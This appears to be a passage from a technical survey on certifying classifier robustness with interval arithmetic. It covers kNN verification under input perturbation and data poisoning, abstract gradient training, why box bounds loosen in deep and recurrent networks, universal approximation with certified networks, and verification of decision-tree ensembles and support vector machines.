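For a single feature, moving the input changes the difference xᵢ − yᵢ to xᵢ − yᵢ + t, with t between −ε and ε. Moving the stored point changes it to xᵢ − yᵢ − t, with t in the same range. Both expressions cover the same interval, so the distance intervals, votes and returned labels are also the same. One run of the verifier therefore certifies a prediction against both attacks. Fassina and colleagues added this equivalence to NAVe's theory in 2024.

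Poisoning the data is a stronger attack than moving the input, because the attacker can move each stored point in a different direction, whereas moving the input changes all distances together. In the three-point example with k = 2, the attacker can move the second red point from (8, 4) to (9, 5), at distance 8 from the input, and the green point from (9, 4) to (8, 4), at distance 6. The two nearest points are then one red and one green, so the vote is tied. NAVe's failure to certify k = 2 is therefore correct when training points can move, although it was a false alarm when only the input could.

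More generally, if the intervals of two stored points overlap by more than a single value, an attacker who moves the points separately can put either one ahead of the other. The dominance test then loses no precision, and only the vote count can cause a false alarm. Resilience to this kind of poisoning implies stability, because shifting all stored points by the same amount has the same effect as shifting the input the other way. Stability does not imply resilience, as the example shows. A more precise verifier for moved inputs would certify k = 2 there, but its certificate would not hold for poisoned data.

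For the bounds to be equal, the region must also have the same shape around every point, which clipping can prevent. Suppose features must stay between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1, the input is 0.95, and a stored value is 0.5. The input can move only within [0.85, 1], so its distance from the stored value lies in [0.35, 0.5]. If the stored value moves instead, it can take any value in [0.4, 0.6], and the distance lies in [0.35, 0.55]. A certificate computed without clipping still covers both cases.

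Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, consider a different kind of poisoning from small shifts of every stored point. They assume that up to n training points are malicious, and check whether removing any set of up to n points would change the prediction. With 1,000 training points and n = 3, there are about 167 million such sets. Their method first runs a quick, sound test. If that test is inconclusive, the method uses properties that every counterexample must share to narrow the search for a set whose removal changes the label. On CIFAR-10 with n = 150, the method settled all test cases, while two earlier methods settled 36% and 10%.

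Li and colleagues also account for the choice of k, which NAVe treats as fixed. Programs often choose k by cross-validation, which splits the training data into groups and tests how well each candidate k classifies one group using the others. A malicious training point far from the input can change the prediction by changing k, for example from 3 to 5. A NAVe certificate against poisoning does not rule out this effect unless the user fixed k in advance.

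### Why networks need a different method

A certificate for a network over a box of inputs does not cover changes to the training data. Changing one training example can affect every weight. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, bound this effect by giving each parameter (each weight and added constant) its own interval and updating the intervals at every training step. The small network from the previous section has 79,510 parameters, so the method must maintain that many intervals.

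Ordinary training processes the examples in batches. For each example it computes the gradient, which measures how quickly the prediction error changes as each parameter increases. It then averages the gradients over the batch and subtracts α times the average from the parameters. Abstract Gradient Training replaces each part of this step with an interval version.

1. It passes each training example through the network to bound the outputs. Both the example and the weights may now be intervals, so the rule for an affine layer with fixed weights no longer applies, and the method needs products of two intervals.
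2. It works backwards through the layers to bound the gradient for each example.
3. It combines these bounds over the batch, allowing for the number of examples that the attacker may change.
4. It updates the parameter intervals. The new lower end is the old one minus α times the upper bound on the average gradient, and the new upper end is the old one minus α times the lower bound.

The third step depends on the attack. If the attacker may alter up to n examples slightly, the method calculates how far an alteration could move each example's gradient bound, and adds the n largest effects. If the attacker may remove up to n examples from a batch of b, the new upper bound is the average of the b − n largest upper bounds. If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, their gradients have no limit, so training must clip every entry of every gradient to [−κ, κ]. Each inserted example can then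 shift each entry of the sum by at most κ.

After training, the parameter intervals contain every network the attacker could have produced. To certify a prediction, the method passes the test input through the network with these intervals in place of the weights and checks the resulting outputs. The certificate holds only for the starting point, order of training examples and training settings that were fixed in advance.

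Boxes lose precision at every step of this process. Consider a model with a single parameter θ and the error θ², whose gradient is 2θ. With step size α = 0.25, a training step replaces θ with θ − 0.5θ, which is half of θ. If θ lies in [0, 1], it must lie in [0, 0.5] after the step. The interval calculation treats θ and its gradient as independent, so it subtracts [0, 0.5] from [0, 1] and obtains [−0.5, 1]. This interval is three times as wide as the true range, and the next step widens it to [−1, 1.25].

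Under the update rule, the width of each new parameter interval equals the old width plus α times the width of the gradient interval. The width can therefore never decrease, even where real training would bring different starting values together.

Combining the gradients loosens the bounds further, because the method picks the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. It also allows n changed examples in every batch, as if the attacker could start afresh each time. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. The bounds are also looser for the usual multi-class loss function than for regression or two-class classification. The calculation typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training.

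Avoiding the loss of precision takes much more computation. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) put the changes to the data, all training steps and the final prediction into a single optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They certified small linear models exactly.

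## Why boxes lose precision

Interval bound propagation and NAVe both leave some stable inputs uncertified because a box does not record how quantities depend on each other. The verifier must therefore allow for combinations of values that no input can produce.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this loss of precision with the expression x − x. If x lies in [0, 1], the true result is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. A result of 1 would require the first x to equal 1 while the second equals 0.

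### Two layers of a network

Suppose that a network has two affine layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no ReLU between them. The layers' constants shift the centre of a box but not its radii, so they can be ignored. If an attacker adds d to the input, with every entry of d between −ε and ε, the output changes by W₂W₁d. Together the two layers act as one affine layer with weights W₂W₁, and the affine rule is exact for a single layer whose inputs vary independently. The true output radii are therefore

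|W₂W₁|ε,

where ε stands for a vector with the radius in every entry. IBP applies the affine rule to each layer in turn. The hidden units get the radii |W₁|ε, and the outputs get

|W₂||W₁|ε.

An input feature can affect an output through any of the hidden units. The weight of each path is the product of the two weights along it. The true radius is calculated by adding up the weights of all paths from a feature to an output and then taking the absolute value, so paths with opposite signs cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each path's weight before adding, which prevents cancellation, so its radius is never smaller than the true one. The two are equal only if, for each feature and output, all paths with non-zero weight have the same sign.

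In the two-unit network that IBP failed to certify, x₂ reaches the output along one path of weight 1 and another of weight −1. Its true effect is zero, but IBP adds 2ε to the radius.

The same formulas hold for a ReLU network as long as no hidden unit's input changes sign within the box. Units with positive inputs pass them through unchanged, and units with negative inputs output zero and drop out of the product. If some inputs change sign, the network is not linear across the box and the formulas are only approximate, but precision is lost for the same reason.

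### Two distances from one input

For kNN, the corresponding loss occurs when the verifier compares two distances. The following derivation is worked out here from the definitions. Let p and q be stored points, and suppose that the verifier must show that p is nearer than q to every altered input x + d. Write ‖·‖ for Euclidean length and ‖·‖₁ for Manhattan length, and let

G = ‖x − q‖² − ‖x − p‖²

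be the gap between the squared distances from the unaltered input. Expanding the squares for the altered input gives

‖x + d − q‖² − ‖x + d − p‖² = G + 2d·(p − q).

The term ‖d‖² occurs in both squared distances and cancels. An attacker who wants q to come nearer moves each feature by ε in whichever direction makes d·(p − q) smaller, which lowers the gap to G − 2ε‖p − q‖₁. So p is nearer throughout the box exactly when

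G > 2ε‖p − q‖₁.

The dominance test instead compares the largest possible distance to p with the smallest possible distance to q. With n features, the upper end of p's interval is

‖x − p‖² + 2ε‖x − p‖₁ + nε².

If every feature of q differs from that of x by at least ε, the lower end of q's interval is

‖x − q‖² − 2ε‖x − q‖₁ + nε².

The test succeeds when p's upper end is below q's lower end, which means that

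G > 2ε(‖x − p‖₁ + ‖x − q‖₁).

By the triangle inequality, ‖p − q‖₁ is at most ‖p − x‖₁ + ‖x − q‖₁. The interval test therefore requires a gap at least as large as the true condition does, and usually a larger one. If some features of q are within ε of x, the test requires a still larger gap, because a squared difference cannot fall below zero.

With a single feature and x = 0, p = 2, q = 3 and ε = 1, the squared distances from x to q and p differ by 9 − 4 = 5. The true condition requires a difference of more than 2, so p is nearer than q for every input within ε of x. The interval test requires more than 10, so it fails, and the intervals [1, 9] and [4, 16] overlap. p stays nearer for every radius below 2.5, where an altered input first reaches the midpoint between p and q. The interval test succeeds only for radii below 0.5, which is a fifth of the true limit.

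How much precision the test loses depends on where the input x lies. If every feature of x is between the corresponding features of p and q, the two conditions agree. The loss is greatest when p and q are close together and both are far from x. For three points drawn independently from the same distribution, the Manhattan distances between them are equal on average. With many features and a small radius, the interval test then requires a gap about twice as large as necessary.

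The test loses more if the classifier itself uses the Manhattan distance. Suppose every feature of p and q differs from that of x by at least ε. In features where p and q lie on the same side of x, moving the input changes both distances equally and leaves the gap unchanged. The gap can shrink only in features where x lies between p and q, by 2ε in each. If there are m such features, the true condition requires a gap above 2εm, but the interval test requires one above 2εn. For three independent random points, x is the middle value in about a third of the features, so the test requires a gap about three times as large as necessary.

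Gowal and colleagues avoided a similar loss of precision in networks by merging the final subtraction with the last affine layer. A kNN verifier could also subtract before bounding, by computing G − 2ε‖p − q‖₁ directly. It would then need one calculation for each pair of stored points compared, instead of one interval per point, and the vote count could still lose precision.

### How the loss grows with depth

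In a deep network, this loss recurs at every layer. Each layer's results are enclosed in a new box, whose corners include combinations of values that never occur, and the next layer's bounds must cover those combinations too. Numerical analysts call the resulting growth of the boxes the wrapping effect.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) calculates how fast boxes grow in a network whose layers only rotate or reflect their inputs, leaving all lengths unchanged. A random layer with n units needs an output box about √(2n/π) times as wide as its input box. A chain of k such layers is again a rotation or reflection, so the tightest box around its outputs is still about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box. IBP widens the box by this factor at every layer, so its final box is about (√(2n/π))^k times as wide. With 100 units and five layers,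 the tightest box is about 8 times as wide as the input box, and the IBP box is about 32,000 times as wide.

The effect matters most in recurrent networks, which read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and update a list of numbers called the state. Each token adds another pass through the same layer, so the depth of the calculation grows with the text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example with two numbers in the state, h₁ and h₂, and an input x between −ε and ε at every step. The new values are

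0.6(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5x and 0.6(h₂ − h₁) + 0.5x.

Apart from the input, this update rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85% of its length, so old disturbances fade and the state never becomes longer than about 4.7ε. Interval arithmetic, however, gives each new number a radius of 0.6(r + r) + 0.5ε = 1.2r + 0.5ε if both old numbers have intervals of radius r. Starting from a state of zero, the radius after t steps is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

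| Steps | True radius of h₁ | IBP radius of h₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| 2 | 1.10ε | 1.10ε |
| 3 | 1.46ε | 1.82ε |
| 10 | 2.51ε | 12.98ε |
| 50 | 3.03ε | about 22,700ε |

A square turned by 45 degrees fits only into an upright square that is at least √2, or about 1.41, times as wide. The update shrinks the state by a factor of 0.85, but enclosing the result in a new box widens it by a factor of 1.41, so the overall growth factor is 0.85 × 1.41, or about 1.2.

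The loss disappears when the numbers in the state do not mix. In Mamba, minGRU and some related models, each number h in the state has its own update,

new h = a·h + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on recent tokens. Multiplying by a changes no signs and combines no numbers, so nothing could have cancelled. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given intervals for a and u at each step, interval propagation can compute the exact range of every h after any number of steps. Boxes therefore add no loss over time. They can still lose precision in computing the intervals for a and u, and in treating a and u as independent when both depend on the same tokens.

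Their measurements on small classifiers of film reviews fit this account. They divided the margin that IBP loses by the margin that very small changes to the input can actually remove. In ten models whose state numbers do not mix, this ratio changed little, by factors between 0.69 and 1.06, as the text placed before the review grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens. After ordinary training the ratio was always large, between 508 and 178,000, but training for certification reduced it to about 2.

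In two models whose states rotate, the ratio was about 10⁶⁵ before any extra text, and with 1,024 extra tokens the bounds overflowed the computer's number format on almost every review. When Xie and Alanwar instead enclosed each rotating pair of numbers in a disk, the ratios for the same two models were between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length, because rotating a disk does not widen it.

Older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU, mix the state in more complicated ways and have the same problem. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM whose true range of states shrinks in proportion to ε, while its box grows to a width of at least 0.94 however small ε is. In trained LSTM and GRU models, they measured how much a single token could change before boxes could no longer certify the prediction. For a token 16 steps before the most recent one, this limit was at most 0.012% of the limit for the most recent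 token.

kNN has no such depth, because each distance interval comes directly from the original box. A comparison between two points can lose a great deal, but the loss does not multiply from layer to layer.

### Networks that suit interval analysis

The precision of interval bounds depends on how a network computes a function, so two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that exactly compute the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. For inputs in [0, 1], interval analysis returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the correct range, [0, 1], for the other.

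This raises the question of whether a suitable network always exists. The main theorem of Baader and colleagues gives a positive answer under three premises:

- the target f is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs;
- the user accepts some error δ, which may be as small as desired but not zero;
- the network may be as large as necessary.

Then there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds, for every box in the set, extend at most δ beyond the true range of f at either end. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees only that some network comes within δ of f at each point, and does not cover interval bounds.

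The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds one small network per slice. Each small network is a sum of "bumps" on a fine grid, where a bump equals 1 on one grid box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. The sum is capped at 1, so the interval for each small network lies within [0, 1], and no slice can add an error larger than its height.

If f lies well above a slice on an input box, one bump covers the whole box and the interval is exactly [1, 1]. If f lies well below the slice, the interval is exactly [0, 0]. Because these intervals have zero width, ignoring dependence between values adds no error. Only slices near the minimum or maximum of f on the box can be imprecise, and at most two of them affect each end, so the total error is at most δ.

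*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid, and derived a consequence for classification. Suppose a classifier f assigns one class when its output is below 0.5 and another otherwise. Suppose also that f is stable at a fixed radius ε around each input of interest, and that its output never equals 0.5 in those regions. The output then stays at least some distance δ′ from 0.5. A network with interval error below δ′ gives the same labels as f on those inputs, and interval analysis proves the network stable at radius ε around each one.

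These proofs describe how to build the network, but it is far too large to use because its size grows exponentially with the number of input features. For a digit image of 784 pixels, a grid with only ten steps per pixel has 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

Wang and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can turn every network into one with accurate interval bounds. If one existed, a single interval calculation on the new network would give the approximate range of the original. For outputs between 0 and 1 and an error below 1/2, finding that range is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. So even someone who already has a robust network may be unable to find an interval-provable version of it.

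### Three points on a line

In their 2021 paper on the limits of interval arithmetic, Mirman and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. The sign of the network's output gives the label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network can be robust on all three at every radius below 1. They show that no ReLU network, of any depth or size, allows interval analysis to prove this for every radius below 1.

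The proof assumes that such a network f exists and derives a contradiction.

1. The output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. A ReLU network is continuous, so f(−1) = f(1) = 0.
2. Mirman and colleagues prove a general fact about ReLU networks. If a network has the same output at two different inputs, some interval [a, b] strictly between those inputs has interval bounds that include this output.
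3. There is therefore an interval [a, b] strictly inside (−1, 1) whose bounds include 0.
4. A radius just below 1 around the middle point covers [a, b], so its bounds include 0 too, and the certificate fails.

This does not contradict the existence theorems, because they fix the radius before choosing the network. Mirman and colleagues require one network to work for all radii up to the limit. A network with two hidden units shows the difference. Choose any r below 1 and let

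f(x) = 1 − [ReLU(x − r) + ReLU(−x − r)] / (1 − r).

For x in [−r, r], both ReLU terms are zero and interval analysis returns [1, 1]. For x in [2 − r, 2 + r], the first term is at least 2 − 2r and the second is zero, so the output is at most −1. By symmetry, the same bound holds for x in [−2 − r, −2 + r]. Interval analysis therefore certifies all three points at radius r, however close r is to 1.

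The middle point is robust at every radius below 1, but for this network interval analysis proves this only for radii below (1 + r)/2. Beyond that, the bounds allow both ReLU terms to be large together, which is impossible because x would have to be near 1 and near −1 at once. The limit is 0.95 for a network designed for r = 0.9, and 0.975 for one designed for r = 0.95. Designing for a larger r raises the limit, but interval analysis does not prove robustness at every radius below 1 for any of these networks.

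Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the accuracy gap between ordinary and provably robust networks. It can explain at most part of that gap, because benchmarks fix the radius in advance, and for a fixed radius the existence theorems apply if a suitable target function exists. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to find an interval-provable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed.

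Another theorem of Mirman and colleagues does hold at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating class labels. For a radius α of at most 1, interval analysis cannot certify any one-hidden-layer ReLU network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points. That is nine points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at 0.1.

The reason is again cancellation. In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU unit that becomes active at some point on the line stays active for all points further in that direction. To make the output alternate, units that become active further along must reverse the slopes produced by earlier ones. These slopes cancel in the network, but IBP adds their absolute values, so the bounds become too wide towards at least one end of the line. Mirman and colleagues show that one-hidden-layer networks that are robust on such data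 exist at every radius below 1, so the obstacle is the interval analysis. The networks in the existence theorems avoid this limit because they have more layers; according to Mirman and colleagues, Wang's construction needs two hidden layers.

kNN has no difficulty with the three-point dataset. Let the three points be the stored examples and take k = 1. For the input 0 and a radius r, the distance to the stored point at 0 lies in [0, r], and the distances to the other two lie in [2 − r, 2 + r]. The dominance test succeeds whenever r is below 1, and the same holds for the inputs −2 and 2. Interval analysis of kNN therefore proves stability at every radius below 1, which it cannot do for any ReLU network on these points.

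One reason is that each input coincides with a stored point, so the triangle inequality holds with equality. For other inputs, the test can still fail. Another is that a distance calculation uses the absolute value as a single operation, which is exact on intervals. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but for x in [−r, r] interval analysis then returns [0, 2r] instead of [0, r]. Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply to activation functions such as the absolute value. In their preliminary experiments, however, replacing ReLU with such functions made networks no easier to train or verify.

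### Networks with finitely many numbers

All these theorems assume exact real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a stronger existence theorem for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. For any target function, rounded to the available numbers, there is a network whose interval bounds exactly match the target's minimum and maximum over every box of inputs between −1 and 1. The error δ is zero, and the target need not be continuous.

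The three-point argument shows why this is possible. Floating-point numbers, unlike real numbers, include a largest radius below 1, so certifying every radius below 1 means certifying that one. A continuous output over the real numbers must pass through zero between the classes, but a floating-point output can jump from positive to negative between neighbouring numbers without being zero. The impossibility theorem remains true for real numbers, but its premises do not hold for the program a computer runs.

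The older existence proofs do not carry over directly to floating-point arithmetic, because rounding breaks their constructions. Baader and colleagues use a small network that returns the smaller of two numbers, but with rounding it can return 0 for the inputs 1 and a tiny positive number, because 1 plus the tiny number rounds to 1. Hwang and colleagues instead use rounding to create sharp steps. This lets even a network whose activation function returns its input unchanged represent any function of finitely many inputs, although in exact arithmetic it could compute only affine functions. Their interval calculation follows the network's rounding and order of operations, so the guarantee assumes that the running program keeps that order.

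This theorem, too, proves that a suitable network exists but doesn't give a practical design. Each feature can take about 2.1 billion single-precision values between −1 and 1, and the construction combines separate parts for an enormous number of boxes. Hwang and colleagues report that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones remain below 63%. Their theorem shows that this gap is not due to a basic limit on what floating-point networks can represent, but it could still be due to the size of the required network or the difficulty of finding it.

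Certified training tries to find network weights that compute a similar function with tighter intervals. A kNN classifier has no weights to adjust, and its distance intervals are fixed once the user has chosen the stored points, k and the distance. Proving more about the same classifier therefore requires a more precise verifier.

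## Box methods for decision trees and support vector machines

For some classifiers, most clearly decision trees, a verifier can use boxes without losing precision. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that each compare one feature with a threshold. An input's path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds the label.

### One tree

A decision tree with two tests could label an input red if x₁ ≤ 5, and otherwise green if x₂ ≤ 3 and red if not. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf always fill a box. The table lists this tree's three boxes and the changes that would move the input (4, 4.5) into each.

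| Leaf | Box | Label | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Radius needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | x₁ ≤ 5 | red | none | none | 0 |
| B | x₁ > 5, x₂ ≤ 3 | green | more than 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | x₁ > 5, x₂ > 3 | red | more than 1 | none | more than 1 |

Both features can change at once, so the radius needed is the larger of the two changes. At a radius of 1.2, the perturbation region is [2.8, 5.2] × [3.3, 5.7]. It overlaps leaves A and C, but both are red, so the tree is stable. The region first touches the green leaf at a radius of 1.5, so the tree is stable at every smaller radius.

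Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, use this calculation to find the exact size of the smallest harmful change, in time proportional to the number of nodes in the tree. The answer is exact because two boxes overlap whenever their intervals overlap in every feature. It remains exact when a path tests the same feature several times, because each test only shortens that feature's interval.

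Exactness depends on each test using a single feature. The test x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 cuts the box [0, 1] × [0, 1] along its diagonal, and the smallest box around either half is the original box. For tests on the sum or difference of two features, *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) suggests octagons, a domain that also bounds such sums and differences.

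### Many trees, one input

People usually combine many trees into an ensemble. A random forest trains trees on random samples of the data and combines their outputs by averaging or voting. Gradient boosting trains each tree to correct the errors of the trees before it, and adds up the outputs of all the trees. With two classes, each leaf can hold a number, and the sign of the sum gives the label.

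Suppose an ensemble has two trees and one feature, x, which may range over [4, 6]. The first tree returns −1 if x ≤ 4.5 and 3 otherwise. The second returns 3 if x ≤ 5.5 and −1 otherwise.

| Input | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 ≤ x ≤ 4.5 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4.5 < x ≤ 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5.5 < x ≤ 6 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The sum is always positive, so the ensemble is stable. A verifier that bounds each tree separately cannot prove this. Each tree can return −1, so the verifier computes a lower bound of −2 for the sum, because it does not account for both trees receiving the same x.

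The leaf boxes show that the two trees cannot both return −1 for the same input. The first tree returns −1 on (−∞, 4.5] and the second on (5.5, ∞), and these boxes do not overlap. Chen and colleagues therefore discard every leaf whose box lies outside the perturbation region and check which of the remaining boxes overlap. An input in the region can reach a given combination of leaves, one per tree, only if their boxes share a point inside the region.

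Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. For intervals, this holds because if every two overlap, the largest lower end is at most the smallest upper end. Applying this to each feature gives the result for boxes. Other shapes need not have this property. For example, every two sides of a triangle meet, but the three sides have no point in common.

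The difficulty is the number of leaf combinations. Ten trees with four reachable leaves each have up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, and a hundred such trees have up to about 10⁶⁰. Fewer combinations overlap when there are few features. With a single feature and three thresholds per tree, ten trees cut the line into at most 31 pieces. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that the running time grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. Both bounds are very large when there are many trees and many features, and the general problem is NP-complete.

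Their practical method merges only a few trees at a time. Within each group, it lists the combinations of leaves that overlap and replaces each combination with the box where its leaves overlap. It then adds up the groups' worst values. The sum is a sound bound, and merging the groups further tightens it until it becomes exact. On standard boosted trees for nine datasets, the method's lower bound on the smallest harmful change averaged between 66% and 100% of the exact value. For HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions, it reached 79% in 1.3 seconds per input, while the exact method took 68 minutes.

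### Silva

Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, Silva, divides the perturbation region instead of merging trees. It starts with the whole region as one box and bounds each label's total score using the leaves the box can reach. If only the original label can win, that box needs no more work. If the original label cannot win, every input in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and examines each piece.

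In the two-tree example, the first tree splits [4, 6] into [4, 4.5] and (4.5, 6]. The sum is 2 on the first piece and lies in [2, 6] on the second, so Silva certifies the input without splitting along the second tree. If it has to split along every tree, each final piece reaches one leaf per tree, so the scores are exact. Silva is therefore complete when each test uses a single feature.

*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes turning a forest into a single tree by attaching a copy of the next tree to each leaf of the one before. The single-tree method then gives an exact answer, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

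Ranzato and Zanella tested Silva on all 10,000 MNIST test images, letting each pixel change by one brightness step out of 255. A boosted ensemble of 100 trees was robust on 93.0% of the images, and Silva took 147 seconds in total. VoTE, an earlier verifier that also divides the input space into boxes, took 974 seconds on a similar ensemble. A random forest of 50 trees was robust on only 30.2% of the images, although it classified 94.4% of them correctly. Silva reached a definite answer for every image in both tests, so the difference in robustness comes from the ensembles, not from loose bounds.

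The running time can grow quickly, as it did on Sensorless, a dataset with 48 electrical measurements per input. The features ranged from 0 to 1 and the radius was 0.01.

| Boosted trees of depth 7 | Time for 10,000 inputs |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 13 seconds |
| 20 | 108 seconds |
| 25 | 2.3 hours |
| 30 | 6.9 hours |

A few inputs account for much of this time. With 25 trees, Silva settled 99.79% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each, but one took 23 minutes. Users can set a time limit and count the unfinished inputs as unknown. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) therefore argues that Silva, though complete in theory, gives only approximate robustness figures in practical cases.

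Restricting the ensemble is one way to avoid the explosion. If thresholds that different trees apply to the same feature are always more than 2ε apart, at most one tree's output can depend on that feature within the region. An attacker can then push every tree to its worst leaf at the same time, so the sum of the trees' separate bounds is exact. *Verifiable Learning* trains ensembles from a class that can be verified exactly in polynomial time.

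*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) raises another objection, that the box-shaped attacks Silva handles do not represent realistic threats.

General ensembles can still take a long time to verify. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, which depended mostly on the dataset and grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. *CERBO* (2026) addresses a related problem for boosted trees, certifying that a recommended change would reverse an unfavourable decision about a person. Its certifier takes a median of 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds per person, compared with 0.9 to 4.1 seconds for an exact program.

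### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. A linear SVM labels an input x by the sign of a score w·x − b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The score is an affine function of x, so the affine rule from interval bound propagation gives its exact range over a box.

However, the bounds depend on how the score is written. Training expresses it as a sum over the support vectors, the training points that determine the boundary, so each feature appears once for every support vector. If two support vectors contribute 3x and −2x and x lies in [1, 2], interval arithmetic gives [3, 6] − [2, 4] = [−1, 4]. Adding the weights first leaves x, whose range is [1, 2]. Ranzato and Zanella's *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) therefore combines the weights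 before computing any bounds, which makes the method complete for linear SVMs with two classes.

Nonlinear SVMs use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between the input and each support vector. A polynomial kernel raises their dot product to a power, while a radial kernel decreases exponentially with the squared distance between them. Each similarity can be bounded exactly on its own, but all of them depend on the same input, so combining their intervals can overestimate the range of the SVM's output.

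Ranzato and Zanella give an example with four support vectors and a squared kernel. The input is (5, 1) and the radius is 1, so x₁ lies in [4, 6] and x₂ in [0, 2].

| Square | Its exact range | Weight | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (8x₁ + 7x₂)² | [1024, 3844] | 0.000536 | [0.55, 2.06] |
| (10x₁ − 4x₂)² | [1024, 3600] | −0.00378 | [−13.61, −3.87] |
| (8x₁ + x₂)² | [1024, 2500] | −0.000923 | [−2.31, −0.95] |
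| (9x₁ − 5x₂)² | [676, 2916] | 0.00417 | [2.82, 12.16] |

With the constant 3.33, the interval for the score is about [−9.2, 12.7], so the verifier cannot certify the input, even though the true score stays between about 0.9 and 2.3. The interval's lower end combines the largest value of (10x₁ − 4x₂)², at the corner (6, 0), with the smallest value of (9x₁ − 5x₂)², at the opposite corner (4, 2).

Here, too, rewriting the formula helps. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms gives approximately

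−0.065x₁² − 0.028x₁x₂ + 0.069x₂² + 3.33.

Interval arithmetic on this expression returns about [0.7, 2.6], which proves robustness. Expanding the kernel this way is impractical for large inputs. With 784 pixels, a squared kernel produces about 308,000 terms, and a ninth-power kernel produces more than 10²⁰. A radial kernel has no finite expansion of this kind.

Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, SAVer, instead adds affine forms, which record how each intermediate value depends on the input features. These certify the example. For some expressions, intervals give the tighter bound at one end and affine forms at the other, so SAVer computes both and keeps the overlap.

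With more than two classes, even a linear SVM can cause false alarms. SAVer handles SVMs that compare every pair of classes and return the class with the most wins. In one example with five classes and two permitted inputs, class 1 wins three comparisons on each input. Class 5 wins two on each, but a different two, so the upper bound of its vote interval is four and SAVer cannot rule out class 5. NAVe loses precision in the same way when it counts votes for kNN.

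The 2019 experiments used MNIST and counted only images that the SVM classified correctly. For the radial kernel, SAVer proved 99.83% of these robust at a radius of 0.01, 93.58% at 0.05 and 16.38% at 0.1, taking about 0.4 seconds per image. Intervals alone took a few milliseconds per image but proved fewer images robust.

SAVer also verified robustness to attacks that replace only the border of an image. A box represents the set of possible altered images exactly. For a border two pixels wide, SAVer proved robustness for 99.64% of the digit images, which have little information near their edges, but for only 4.71% of the images in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs.

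On the first 100 MNIST test images, Ranzato and Zanella compared SAVer with DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. At a radius of 0.03, SAVer proved the radial SVM robust on every image it classified correctly. DeepPoly proved robustness for about 80% with a network trained on attacked images and about 10% with an ordinarily trained one. Both verifiers are incomplete, so these figures are not proof that the SVM was more robust. They are also weak evidence about networks trained for certification.

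### How often each feature occurs

These cases follow a general rule of interval arithmetic. If each input feature appears only once in an expression, and every operation is exact for independent inputs, the final range is exact. This is because the two sides of any sum or product depend on different features, so any value of one can occur with any value of the other. If a feature appears more than once, the bounds can be loose.

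| Computation | Occurrences of a feature | Interval bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of a linear SVM with combined weights | One | Exact |
| Distance to one stored point in kNN | One | Exact |
| Comparison of two distances in kNN | Two | Often loose |
| Sum of separately bounded trees | Up to one or more per tree | Often loose |
| Score of an SVM with a nonlinear kernel | At least one per support vector | Often loose |
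| Output of a deep network | One per path from the feature to the output | Usually loose, increasingly so with depth |

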